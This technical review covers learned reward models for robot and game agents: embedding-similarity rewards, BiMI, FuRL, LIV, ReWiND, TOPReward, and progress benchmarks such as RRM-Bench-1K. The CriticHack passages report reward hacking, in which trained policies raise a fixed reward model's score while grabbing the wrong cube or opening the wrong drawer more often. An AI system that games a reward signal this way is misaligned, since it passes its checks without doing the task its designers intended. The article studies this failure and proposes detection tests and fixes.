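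An overestimate can trap an agent. Suppose the agent stands on a ledge from which it can collect a reward of 1 on the 50th step, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5. The true value of the ledge is 0.61, and if the estimates along the route are correct, walking on is also worth 0.61 in the altered task. If h is 0.9 at the ledge, standing still earns 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45 per step, which adds up to 0.88 with the altered task's discount of 0.495. This is more than 0.61, so the agent stays. If h is 0 at the ledge, standing still earns nothing and the agent walks on.

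### Why overestimates can cost more

Cheng and colleagues divide the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. One comes from not yet having solved the altered task. The other, the bias, comes from solving the altered task instead of the original one, and it is at most

(1 − λ)γ × ( Σ (λγ)ᵗ⁻¹ E\*[V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)] + Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E_π[h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ)] )

where both sums start at t = 1. V\* is the best value in the original task and Ṽ the best value in the altered one. E\* averages over the states that the best policy visits, and E_π over the states that the agent visits.

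Underestimates enlarge the left-hand sum and overestimates enlarge the right-hand one, but the left-hand sum is discounted much more heavily. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.1 at every step adds about 0.2 to the left-hand sum, while an excess of 0.1 over Ṽ at every step adds 10 to the right-hand sum. The agent also chooses which states count in the right-hand sum, and it favors overestimated ones.

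The right-hand sum cannot be positive if the heuristic is pessimistic, which Cheng and colleagues define by a condition on every state:

maxₐ E[r + γh(s')] ≥ h(s)

The condition is that looking one step ahead must never lower the estimate. Huang and colleagues show that a single overrated state breaks this condition unless the states after it are also overrated. They conclude that false positives remove the protection but false negatives do not.

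This conclusion needs several assumptions:

- **Recognizable states.** Each instruction must correspond to states in which the agent has fulfilled it. "Avoid the skulls" does not.
- **No shortcuts.** An agent that failed an instruction must have to go back and carry it out, or else its high estimate may be correct. In the three-room experiment, agents with the novelty bonus jumped straight to a rope and skipped the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions.
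- **Pessimism in the strict sense.** Estimates that are never too high can still violate the condition. In the earlier three-state example, let h(A) be 0.9, which is correct, and let h(B) be 0 instead of 1. Looking ahead from A gives 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is below 0.9. A false negative at B has therefore broken the condition at A.
- **A bound that reflects learning speed.** The inequality limits the bias but does not determine it. Huang and colleagues could not derive a comparable limit for overestimates, so they show that a guarantee disappears, not that learning must become slower.

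The proof also concerns an agent with a shortened discount, but the training procedure Huang and colleagues publish uses the ordinary discount. The experiments therefore support their claim better than the proof does.

### BiMI

The repair that Huang and colleagues propose is BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. It changes the similarity reward in three ways.

**A calibrated threshold.** The program scores a set of episodes that are known to match their instructions, and chooses a threshold q that at least 90% of them pass. In a set of 100, that means roughly the tenth-lowest score. (The published pseudocode appears to take the 90th percentile instead, which would reject about nine in ten correct examples. The CLIP models recognized 95% to 98% of correct examples in testing, which fits the lower threshold.)

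The agent receives a one-time binary reward when the score first passes q, and the program then moves on to the next instruction. The agent can no longer build up reward from many mediocre matches.

**A deduction for frequent signals.** If the score for "climb the ladder" passes the threshold all the time, passing it says little about ladders. Mutual information expresses this idea. For an instruction l and a recent stretch of behaviour τ, it is the average of

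log p(l | τ) − log p(l)

where p(l | τ) is the probability that this behaviour fulfils the instruction, and p(l) is how often the instruction is fulfilled in general. For more stable training, the researchers drop the logarithms. They also replace p(l | τ) with 1 or 0, depending on the threshold, and allow no negative rewards:

reward = max( 1[score ≥ q] − p(l), 0 )

The program estimates p(l) as the share of time steps in the previous training round on which the score passed q. If the score passed q on 2% of steps, the reward for passing is 0.98, and if it passed on 60%, the reward is 0.40.

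The deduction lowers the reward for common successes as well as for false positives. In Crafter, an agent has to drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces its reward for doing so. The deduction also lowers the reward for reaching an end state that lasts. If a robot opens a drawer at step 40 of 200 and the drawer stays open, the score passes the threshold on about 80% of steps, so the reward for opening it falls to about 0.2 in the next round.

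### What BiMI gained

| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R version, binary payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R version, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| PixL2R version, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM variant, binary payment only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM variant, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
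| ELLM variant, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that adding BiMI improved PixL2R by an average of 67% and ELLM by an average of 22%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Minigrid, where PixL2R's score tripled from a very low starting point. BiMI without a novelty bonus scored lower than DEIR in all three environments.

Combined with DEIR, the cleaner reward scored more than 50% above DEIR alone in Montezuma, a gain neither raw language reward came close to. In Minigrid, the combination's lead over DEIR was about the size of the variation between runs. In Crafter, it remained far below DEIR and even below plain PPO, so a cleaner reward could not make up for an unsuitable walkthrough.

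### Binary payments and continuous signals

BiMI gives up the continuous signal that made embeddings attractive. The researchers concede that it does little about sparse rewards, and suggest that DEIR helps because it keeps the agent exploring between rewards.

The walkthrough also helps, because each of the 97 instructions Huang and colleagues wrote for Montezuma's Revenge acts as a milestone. They explain the benefit by comparing early training under a sparse reward to a random walk, in which the number of steps needed grows with the square of the distance. Covering a distance of 10 in one go takes time proportional to 100, but covering it in ten equal parts takes 10 × 1 = 10. Real training is not a random walk, but the comparison shows why binary rewards can be enough when there are many of them. With only one instruction, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", there is a single milestone,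 and BiMI would turn the reward back into a sparse one.

Huang and colleagues also note that they chose long tasks with very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration. Potential-based shaping still rewards partly correct behaviour, but it prevents an agent from collecting reward indefinitely from a state with a falsely high score.

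### Correcting the embeddings during training

Another option is to keep the continuous score and correct it with the agent's own experience. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *FuRL* for robot-arm tasks from Meta-World with a sparse reward. They first trained agents on raw similarity to see what would go wrong. An agent told to open a door moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. Adding the sparse reward does not help such an agent, because it never succeeds and so never receives that reward.

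FuRL leaves the large encoders unchanged and adds a small network after each one. These networks adjust the image and text embeddings before the program computes the cosine. Their training penalizes any pair of images that the reward r ranks wrongly:

loss = max( 0, r(worse image) − r(better image) + δ )

The margin δ is the lead the better image should have. An image from a successful episode counts as better than one from a failed episode, and within a successful episode, a later image counts as better than an earlier one. Before the first success, the program ranks images from failed episodes by their distance to a goal image in embedding space.

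To find that first success, the main agent takes turns during each episode with a second agent that learns only from the sparse reward. The second agent can move the arm out of a position where the similarity reward would keep it. Fu and colleagues report that their method performs better on the Meta-World tasks than the underlying learning algorithms alone.

FuRL's added networks are small enough to avoid most of the computation that Huang and colleagues object to in training a large model alongside the agent. Its labels are a bigger weakness. The loss requires images from a success to score higher than images from a failure, even though the first images of each can look identical. It also requires every image from an attempt that almost worked to score lower than the first images of one that did. FuRL also needs a reliable test of success and, at the start, a goal image, so a sentence describing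 the task is not enough.

### Fading the reward

*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) builds on FuRL and reduces the influence of the embeddings as the agent improves. After each episode, a small vision-language model writes a structured critique of what went wrong, and another network turns the critique into a vector. The reward for each step depends on whether the camera image has moved closer to the goal in embedding space and whether it has moved closer to the critique. The goal part uses both the instruction and a goal image.

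The total reward is

r = r_task + m · ρ · r_shaping

where r_task is 1 on success and −1 otherwise. The switch m is 1 on steps where the task reward is negative and 0 on success, so the shaping never adds to the reward for finishing. The weight ρ falls from a maximum to a minimum as the success rate rises. It can also fall when many steps appear to make progress in embedding space, whether or not that progress is real.

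On Meta-World tasks, LAGEA's average success rate was 9.0% higher than the best earlier methods' with random goals and 5.3% higher with fixed goals. On a set of tasks for the Fetch robot, it was 17% higher. The critiques, the retrained embeddings and the fading together produced these gains.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the shaping as potential-based, but they pass each change in potential through tanh, which compresses large values. As a result, rises and falls no longer cancel. Suppose the scaled potential rises in two steps of 1 and drops back in one step of 2. The rises add 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 to the reward, and the drop subtracts 0.96. Ignoring the discount, an agent would gain 0.56 each time it repeated this slow rise and quick fall. Fading the shaping reward limits the damage, but its minimum weight is above zero, so the incentive never disappears entirely.

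### Policies trained against a fixed embedding score

A fixed reward model has no such correction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against fixed reward models and used the simulator to record what the robots did. It counted wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the instructed action on another object and the requested task fails.

One of their rewards was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the last camera image and the instruction, computed with LIV, a pair of image and text encoders made for robot control. The policy generated movements from random noise, and training could only change how often it used each of 24 fixed noise sequences.

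In one task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a blue cube nearby. Over four training runs, with 64 test episodes each, successes fell from 81 to 16 out of 256 and wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 177, while the average cosine rose by less than 0.01. When Luo and colleagues trained on the true outcome instead, successes rose to 226 and the LIV score fell, so for this task the embedding score was higher for the wrong cube.

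When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, LIV training did not reliably change either outcome. In a task to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, none of six runs reliably increased either wrong-object failures or success. The evidence covers only one encoder pair, two tasks and a policy with 24 choices, but it shows that an agent can raise an embedding score while getting much worse at the task.

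### Success and failure rising together

The main results in *CriticHack* concern two larger reward models that do not compute a cosine between embeddings. Robometer, whose training data included failed attempts, outputs a probability of success, and RoboReward-8B outputs a grade from 1 to 5. In these experiments, training could change the whole network that generates movements. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts at the drawer task and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%.

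| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Baumli and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in their CLIP experiments, where the true reward never fell as the CLIP reward rose. The drawer results show that this check is not sufficient, since the robot's success rate rose but it also opened the wrong drawer more often.

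If training maximizes reward but penalizes departures from the initial policy, a standard result is that the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each episode by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32, so the remaining failures must average about 0.18. If we assign every episode its group's average score and set 1/β to 2, the formula raises the share of successes from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. This can happen even if Robometer scores the right drawer higher, as long as it scores the wrong one well above doing nothing useful.

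Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong object. The overall figure was higher because most failures in the sample were easy to recognize, since the robot had achieved little.

The model had largely ignored which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", episodes that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75 against 0.60). When they changed it to "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. This result resembles the one with the red and blue pills, in that the model responded to the kind of task but not to the word that identified the object.

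The effect carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training in simulation, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that needs no training. The test consists of running the initial policy, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average reward for wrong-object failures with the average for the episodes they could replace. In the drawer task, those are all the other episodes. In the stacking task, they are the successful stacks, because the policy mostly chooses between two cube positions. The test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine studies of the full policy, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training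 run.

Their fix uses the simulator to return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position after each episode. The program then renders the images again and scores those. Opening the wrong drawer gets no reward, because the new images show it closed. With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back, so in this form it cannot score training episodes on a real robot.

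### Failures that look like progress

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, studied failures subtler than opening the wrong drawer, using videos of real robots and the judgments of people who had watched them. They tested three reward models: ReWiND, which learns from successful recordings and altered versions of them; GVL, which here used GPT-5 to score the frames; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to predict progress. None of the three simply compares embeddings, and the researchers did not train policies on the scores.

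When two videos showed a robot doing the same task, the models' rankings matched people's 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but 52% to 62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would match 50% of the time. In one video, the robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In another, it lifted a lid and knocked it against a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, and all three models gave high scores.

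Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of recorded failures, and tried adding information about failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failed attempts improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. They also point out that a model's false positive rate is very hard to calibrate from successes alone. This applies to BiMI's threshold too. Because it is set using only correct examples, it controls how many successes the reward misses but not how many failures it accepts.

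## Models trained to judge progress and how they are tested

CLIP's training did not take into account how close a scene was to the end of a task, so any link between its similarity scores and progress is a side effect. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards that scores from frozen models often need normalization, a threshold or differencing before they can serve as rewards.

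Models that judge progress are trained on recordings in which each moment has a target value. Their output can therefore have a fixed scale, so that a half-open drawer scores about 0.5 rather than 0.245. They can take in a sequence of images, which shows whether the drawer is opening or closing, and can learn to recognize setbacks if the training data contain any. However, someone has to collect the recordings, and the models' scores reflect the assumptions behind the labels. PixL2R, for example, equated progress with the share of the video that had elapsed, and most later models do something similar.

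### LIV, an embedding space with a sense of time

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) keeps CLIP's two encoders and cosine similarity but changes their shared embedding space by training on videos. It starts from CLIP's weights and trains on EpicKitchen, a collection of 90,000 annotated clips of people working in kitchens. The model takes a camera image and a goal, given as text or another image, and outputs their similarity.

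Training combines two losses. The first is CLIP's own, which brings the last frame of each clip close to the clip's description. The second arranges the earlier frames around the last one. It treats the scaled similarity V = cos/(1 − γ) as the value of a frame in a task where every step costs 1, so that a frame o and the next frame o' should roughly satisfy

V(o) = −1 + γV(o')

The loss penalizes frames whose value is higher than this, and also raises the value of each clip's first frame to keep all the values from sinking. If the relation held exactly, a frame n steps before the end would have a cosine similarity of 2γⁿ − 1 with the last frame. With γ = 0.98, that is 0.63 at ten steps from the end and −0.27 at fifty. The similarity then measures how many steps remain, which plain CLIP similarity does not. But the model learns only from the routes people took in the videos, so it may still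 overrate a state they never reached, such as a jar lid jammed on crookedly.

In the final version of LIV, the second loss uses only image goals, so a goal text is connected to the earlier frames indirectly, through the last frame. Ma and colleagues also prove that a text version of the second loss would reduce to CLIP's loss if every video were just its last frame repeated.

The reward is the plain change in similarity from one frame to the next, without γ.

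On kitchen videos held out from training, the distance to the goal fell as people worked towards it. The model also gave sensible rewards for many robot videos, although it had never trained on robots. For adapting CLIP to robot data, LIV's loss worked far better than CLIP's own, which uses only the last frame of each video. In planning experiments, LIV outperformed earlier language-based rewards.

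An encoder that learns the order of frames may still fail to distinguish objects. In CriticHack, the cosine reward from LIV led a robot to stack the wrong cube.

### ReWiND and videos played backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, replaced the cosine with a small network that outputs progress directly. Its inputs are the instruction and all the camera images so far. Frozen encoders turn these into embeddings, and a transformer, a network that relates the items of a sequence to one another, combines them into a number meant to lie between 0 and 1. The network learns from three kinds of example:

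- For a video that matches the instruction, the target at frame t of T is t/T.
- For a video of something else, the target is 0 at every frame.
- For a rewound video, the target rises and then falls.

Rewound videos give the network examples of failure without anyone having to record them. To make one, a program cuts a recording at a random frame and appends some of the preceding frames in reverse order. For example, if a 100-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, the program might cut it at frame 60 and then play 20 frames backwards. The progress target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40, and the video looks as if the robot had grasped the cup and let it go.

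The network needs some information about the order of the frames to distinguish pushing from pulling. Transformers usually get this from a position code added to each item. But if every frame had a code, the network could predict t/T largely from the frame number, without using information about the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a code only to the first frame, which marks the start of the video without numbering the other frames.

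ReWiND needs about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings. The researchers added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. They also had a language model write five to ten more instructions for each of their own tasks, which exposed the network to paraphrases during training. They then used the network's scores to train an initial policy on the demonstrations.

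To learn a new task, the robot needs only a description and a signal of success, which a person supplied in the experiments. The reward at each step is

r = progress score + success bonus

where the bonus is zero until the robot succeeds. The robot receives the score itself, not its change, so if the episode ends on success, the bonus has to outweigh the reward for waiting near the goal. A threshold on the score could not replace the person, because the range of scores varied between new tasks.

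The researchers tested ReWiND's rewards on 17 simulated tasks that resembled the training tasks but required new movements, such as closing a door after training on opening one. ReWiND's scores separated matching from mismatched videos and instructions more clearly than those of LIV, RoboCLIP and three other methods. In simulation, policies trained with ReWiND did twice as well as the alternatives. On a real two-armed robot, ReWiND improved the initial policy's success fivefold.

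### Learning from real mistakes

A rewound video is an imperfect substitute for a real failure. Liang and colleagues point out that a dropped object falls forwards in time. A cup that slips from a gripper lands somewhere new, perhaps on its side, whereas in the rewound video it returns to where it stood. Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that this is harmless because the robot will never produce them. However, rewound videos still leave the network without examples of many failures that the robot will produce.

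Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 3,156 episodes of robots handling parcels and storing medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which something went wrong. During an error, the target progress value falls as fast as it had been rising, unless this would take it below zero. For example, if progress stands at 0.4 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame error lowers it to 0.2. After the error, it rises at a new rate that brings it to the planned value by the end of the stage. However, every episode ends in success, so a model trained on this collection learns only about recoverable mistakes.

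Two larger models are also trained on failed attempts. The training data for RoboReward contain both real and artificial failures. A program makes the artificial ones from successful videos, either by changing the instruction or by cutting the video short so that it shows only partial progress. *RoboReward* reports that in a test of 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real episodes, the model's two versions came first and fourth, ahead of much larger models.

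The researchers chose grades from 1 to 5 after comparing reward types in simulation. Policies trained on a learned five-grade or continuous reward did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, but policies trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse. More accurate rewards also led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. These rewards score whole episodes, so the result does not show how accurate a step-by-step signal has to be.

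Robometer predicts progress at each frame, the probability of success, and which of two episodes is better. It learns progress from elapsed time, as ReWiND does. The comparisons also let it learn from failed episodes, where elapsed time would be a misleading label for progress.

### TOPReward and the probability of "True"

A vision-language model that writes text can judge progress without further training. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced GVL, which shows such a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. Shuffling prevents the model from simply giving later frames higher numbers. The method works with some large commercial models but performs poorly with open ones.

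Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models could follow the video but were bad at writing numbers. Their method asks for no number. The prompt contains the video up to time t and the statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, then asks whether the statement is true. Instead of letting the model write an answer, a program reads the probability it assigns to the word "True":

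rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

If this probability rises from 1% to 50% during an episode, the score rises from −4.6 to −0.7. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes. They also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, but this worked less well. They suspect its words became likely as soon as the objects were visible, so an apple on the table would raise the score for "peel the apple".

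With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's scores on 497 successful episodes had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the order of the frames, compared with 0.32 for GVL. Robometer, which was trained on a million episodes, reached 0.86. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different set of recordings, GVL did better than TOPReward, with 0.57 against 0.43. Gemini's interface puts every prompt into a chat format, and in tests with open models, this kind of formatting could lower TOPReward's performance considerably.

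The score also depended on the instruction. Across 150 successful episodes, it averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues rescale each episode's scores to run from 0 to 1 when they plot progress. Rescaling requires the lowest and highest scores of the whole episode, so a robot can use only the raw scores while it is still acting. The researchers used increases in the raw score to give some moments in recorded demonstrations more weight when training a policy to imitate them. This weighting improved results on all six real-robot tasks they tried. For example, the robot put a doll in a box in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 after ordinary imitation. The researchers did not use the raw score for trial-and-error learning.

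### Value-order correlation

The correlations of 0.94 and 0.32 are values of a widely used measure called value-order correlation (VOC). It compares the order of the frames in time with their order by score. For n frames without ties, it is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's place in time and its place by score. If five successive frames score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the second and third are out of order by one place each. The sum is 2, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A score that rises at every frame gets 1, and one that falls at every frame gets −1.

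The flaw is that a clock also gets 1. A program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time has a perfect VOC on every episode. On an episode with a setback, it even beats a correct score. Suppose a drawer opens over six frames and slides shut over the next four:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far open | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

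A score equal to the true opening has a VOC of only 0.15. Researchers usually avoid this problem by computing VOC on successful episodes, where time and progress mostly advance together. But then VOC doesn't test how a model scores an episode when something goes wrong. Reward-Zero's benchmark has the same limitation because it uses six successful episodes shown in order.

A progress score based only on elapsed time also ignores the instruction, so GVL and TOPReward both needed separate tests of whether their scores depend on it. GVL's test paired videos of each of 13 tasks with all 13 task descriptions. VOC was highest for the matching description on nine of the 13 tasks, and for many mismatched pairs the model returned a refusal instead of scores.

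### RRM-Bench-1K

RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026) is a benchmark that focuses on cases where progress doesn't track elapsed time. It consists of the 1,117 videos that Liang and colleagues labelled for camera evidence, which show five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that robots actually produce. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, undone or attempted without success, and a program converted these marks into a progress curve that falls when completed work is undone.

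Four sets of videos, called contrast suites, each separate real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

- **Motion without effect.** The robot makes the right movements but nothing changes, for example when it presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Wrong object or destination.** The grasp and release succeed, but the robot handles the wrong thing or puts it in the wrong place.
- **Achievement later lost.** The robot completes part of the task and then undoes it.
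- **Hidden view.** The camera does not show the evidence needed to judge the task.

The main test is whether a score moves in the right direction from one second to the next. Across all the videos, the true progress changes 17,381 times, and only 1,702 of these changes are decreases. About half of the decreases come at the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% follow a drop or a failed release. Only 66, from seven episodes, come from losing something the robot had already achieved, so results for such losses are based on little evidence.

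### Precision, recall and Macro-F1

Because there are nine rises for every fall, overall accuracy is misleading. A program that always answers "rising" is right 90.2% of the time, more often than any of the models tested. Liang and colleagues therefore report separate figures for rises and falls.

Precision for falls is the share of predicted falls that are real. Recall is the share of real falls that the model predicts. F1 combines them:

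F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, so both count equally even though falls are rare. The program that always predicts a rise has an F1 of 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialized reward models, seven were general vision-language models and one was a model that chooses between fixed answers. The general models used two formats. In the pair format, they received two images one second apart and chose between progress and regress. In the sequence format, they received the whole video and scored each image from 0 to 100.

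| Evaluator | VOC | Precision for falls | Recall for falls | F1 for falls | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (always rising) | 1.00 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.241 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.437 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.554 |
| GVL (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.528 |
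| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.596 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | – | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.553 |

GPT-6.1 Sol achieved the highest Macro-F1, 0.632, when given pairs of images. In this format it detected about 600 of the 1,702 falls and raised about 1,250 false alarms. When given whole videos, it detected about 415 falls but raised only about 150 false alarms, which gave it the highest F1 on falls. The always-rising program beat half of the specialized models that scored a single camera view.

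RoboReward shows that a model can have a high VOC and still be poor at detecting falls in progress. Its VOC is among the highest of the specialized models, but its F1 for falls is the lowest, mainly because its five-level progress scale is too coarse to register most changes. Its output stayed the same on 73% of the changes, and the test counts each of these as a miss.

A large general model with no special training for robots got the best results. Models trained to judge progress do not yet follow setbacks better than it does, though they are usually smaller and cheaper to run. Among the specialized models using one camera, VLAC-Cut had the highest F1 for falls in progress. It was trained on recordings that its makers had annotated for failures and recoveries.

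TOPReward's VOC of 0.38 is far below the 0.94 in its own paper, although both tests used the same 8-billion-parameter model. The videos were different, and this benchmark calculates VOC from the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The change in calculation probably explains little of the gap, since TOPReward's own results were high with both calculations. Liang and colleagues also ran the method through Robometer's code, which may have contributed because TOPReward is so sensitive to the format of its prompt.

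### Setbacks that look like progress

The general models detected drops much more often than wrong placements. They predicted a fall in progress clearly more often after a drop or failed release than they did overall, but hardly more often after the robot had put an object in the wrong place. A wrong placement looks like success unless the model checks the destination against the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback. Robometer and some other specialized models did better on wrong placements, but none detected more than half of the 54 cases.

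In one episode, a robot putting books on a shelf knocked the whole shelf over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine models for this episode, and five of the scores fell almost to zero. VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than it was before the accident. Overall, VLAC-Cut detected 15% of lost achievements and Robometer detected 55%, so a good overall score for detecting such losses does not guarantee that a model will respond to this kind of accident.

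Many models also predict setbacks where there are none. On steps where the robot was making progress, the median specialized model predicted a drop in progress a quarter of the time. An agent rewarded for changes in such a score would lose reward for one correct step in four.

Six of the seven general models still reported progress on most pairs of images when the view showed nothing of the task. The pair format causes part of this failure because it forces the models to choose a direction.

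### Why final scores are more useful than step-by-step scores

The same models were much better at comparing finished episodes. For 28 tasks with several attempts each, Liang and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest final score. With GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, they picked the most complete attempt in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. The tenth of all episodes that Robometer scored highest were all full successes. In RoboReward's top tenth, 93% were full successes, although RoboReward had missed nearly all the falls. A random selection would contain 47%.

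This is partly because the errors in a model's scores can be as large as the progress made in one second. In a successful 15-second episode, progress rises by about 0.067 per second. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.071. The score would then move in the wrong direction over about one in six one-second intervals. But a finished task and a half-finished one differ by 0.5, about seven times that standard deviation, so the model would almost never confuse them.

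Choosing among recorded episodes also leaves them unchanged, whereas a policy in training seeks out whatever the score overrates, as in CriticHack.

Final scores can also fail to distinguish failed attempts from successes. Of 34 failed attempts from the suites on motion without effect and on wrong objects or destinations, 9% received a final score from Robometer as high as that of a typical success at the same task. The share was 50% for VLAC-Cut and 56% for TOPReward. TOPReward's figure may be too high, because the benchmark used scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each video. With this rescaling, a failed attempt whose score peaks at the end finishes at 1, like a success.

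### No CLIP score among the 27

None of the 27 evaluators computes the similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding. Liang and colleagues discuss VLM-RM, RoboCLIP and LIV in their survey, but the published tables contain no results for these methods or for ReWiND. The benchmark therefore provides only indirect evidence about Reward-Zero.

CLIP might do better or worse than the models tested. A score computed from a single image can't depend on how many frames have passed, so it could avoid rising merely with time. But CLIP has trouble with positions and word order, which would probably make its scores less accurate when a robot puts the right object in the wrong place. Reward-Zero's penalty for resembling the first image could also cause errors. If the robot knocked over a shelf, the scene would look less like the first image, so the penalty would shrink and the score could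 rise. Running these methods on the same videos would settle the question, and the researchers have released software for testing new evaluators.

### Yuheng and a scale set by one demonstration

Even a model that recognizes every setback needs a scale for measuring progress. An instruction like "close the drawer" describes the goal but not how much each step toward it counts, so touching the drawer might be 20% of the task or 60%.

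Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, let the user set the scale with one demonstration. The user picks a few images from it and assigns each a progress value. The model receives these images, their values, the instruction and the current image, and outputs a probability πᵢ for each reference image. The progress estimate is the weighted average

p = Σ πᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the value of reference image i. If the references have the values 0, 0.25, 0.70 and 1, and the model gives the second a probability of 0.3 and the third 0.7, progress is 0.565. Changing the values changes the scale without retraining. The demonstration can even show a human hand doing the task.

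The training labels come from a large model, which wrote a rubric defining the stages of each task, then used the rubrics to score every frame of 16,321 successful, flawed and failed episodes. When the researchers trained the same network on elapsed time instead, its average error was about twice as large, which is the most direct evidence here that the labels matter.

In *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured progress by counting completed steps and used elapsed time only within each step. They also trained on false task descriptions whose first steps match the video. If a description matches two of five steps, the target progress stops at 40%, however long the video continues.

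Liu and colleagues tested Yuheng on 1,101 episodes of 90 new tasks. About 60% of the episodes were unsuccessful. The average score combines three checks: whether the model orders moments correctly within an episode, whether it does so across episodes, and whether it places the final state in the correct third of the scale.

| Model | Average score | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
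| Yuheng-27B | 75.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng-4B | 73.3% | 11.3 |
| Robo-Dopamine GRM 2.0 (8B) | 64.9% | 21.9 |
| Robometer-4B | 63.5% | 22.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.3% | 18.5 |

GPT-6-Astra received the same reference images and values as Yuheng and did almost as well without special training. Robo-Dopamine received only the first and last images of the demonstration, and Robometer and RoboReward received none because they cannot use reference images, so some of Yuheng's lead over these three models comes from the extra information. Yuheng was also trained on the kind of scale the test uses, since its training labels and the test labels came from the same rubric procedure, though people checked and corrected the test labels.
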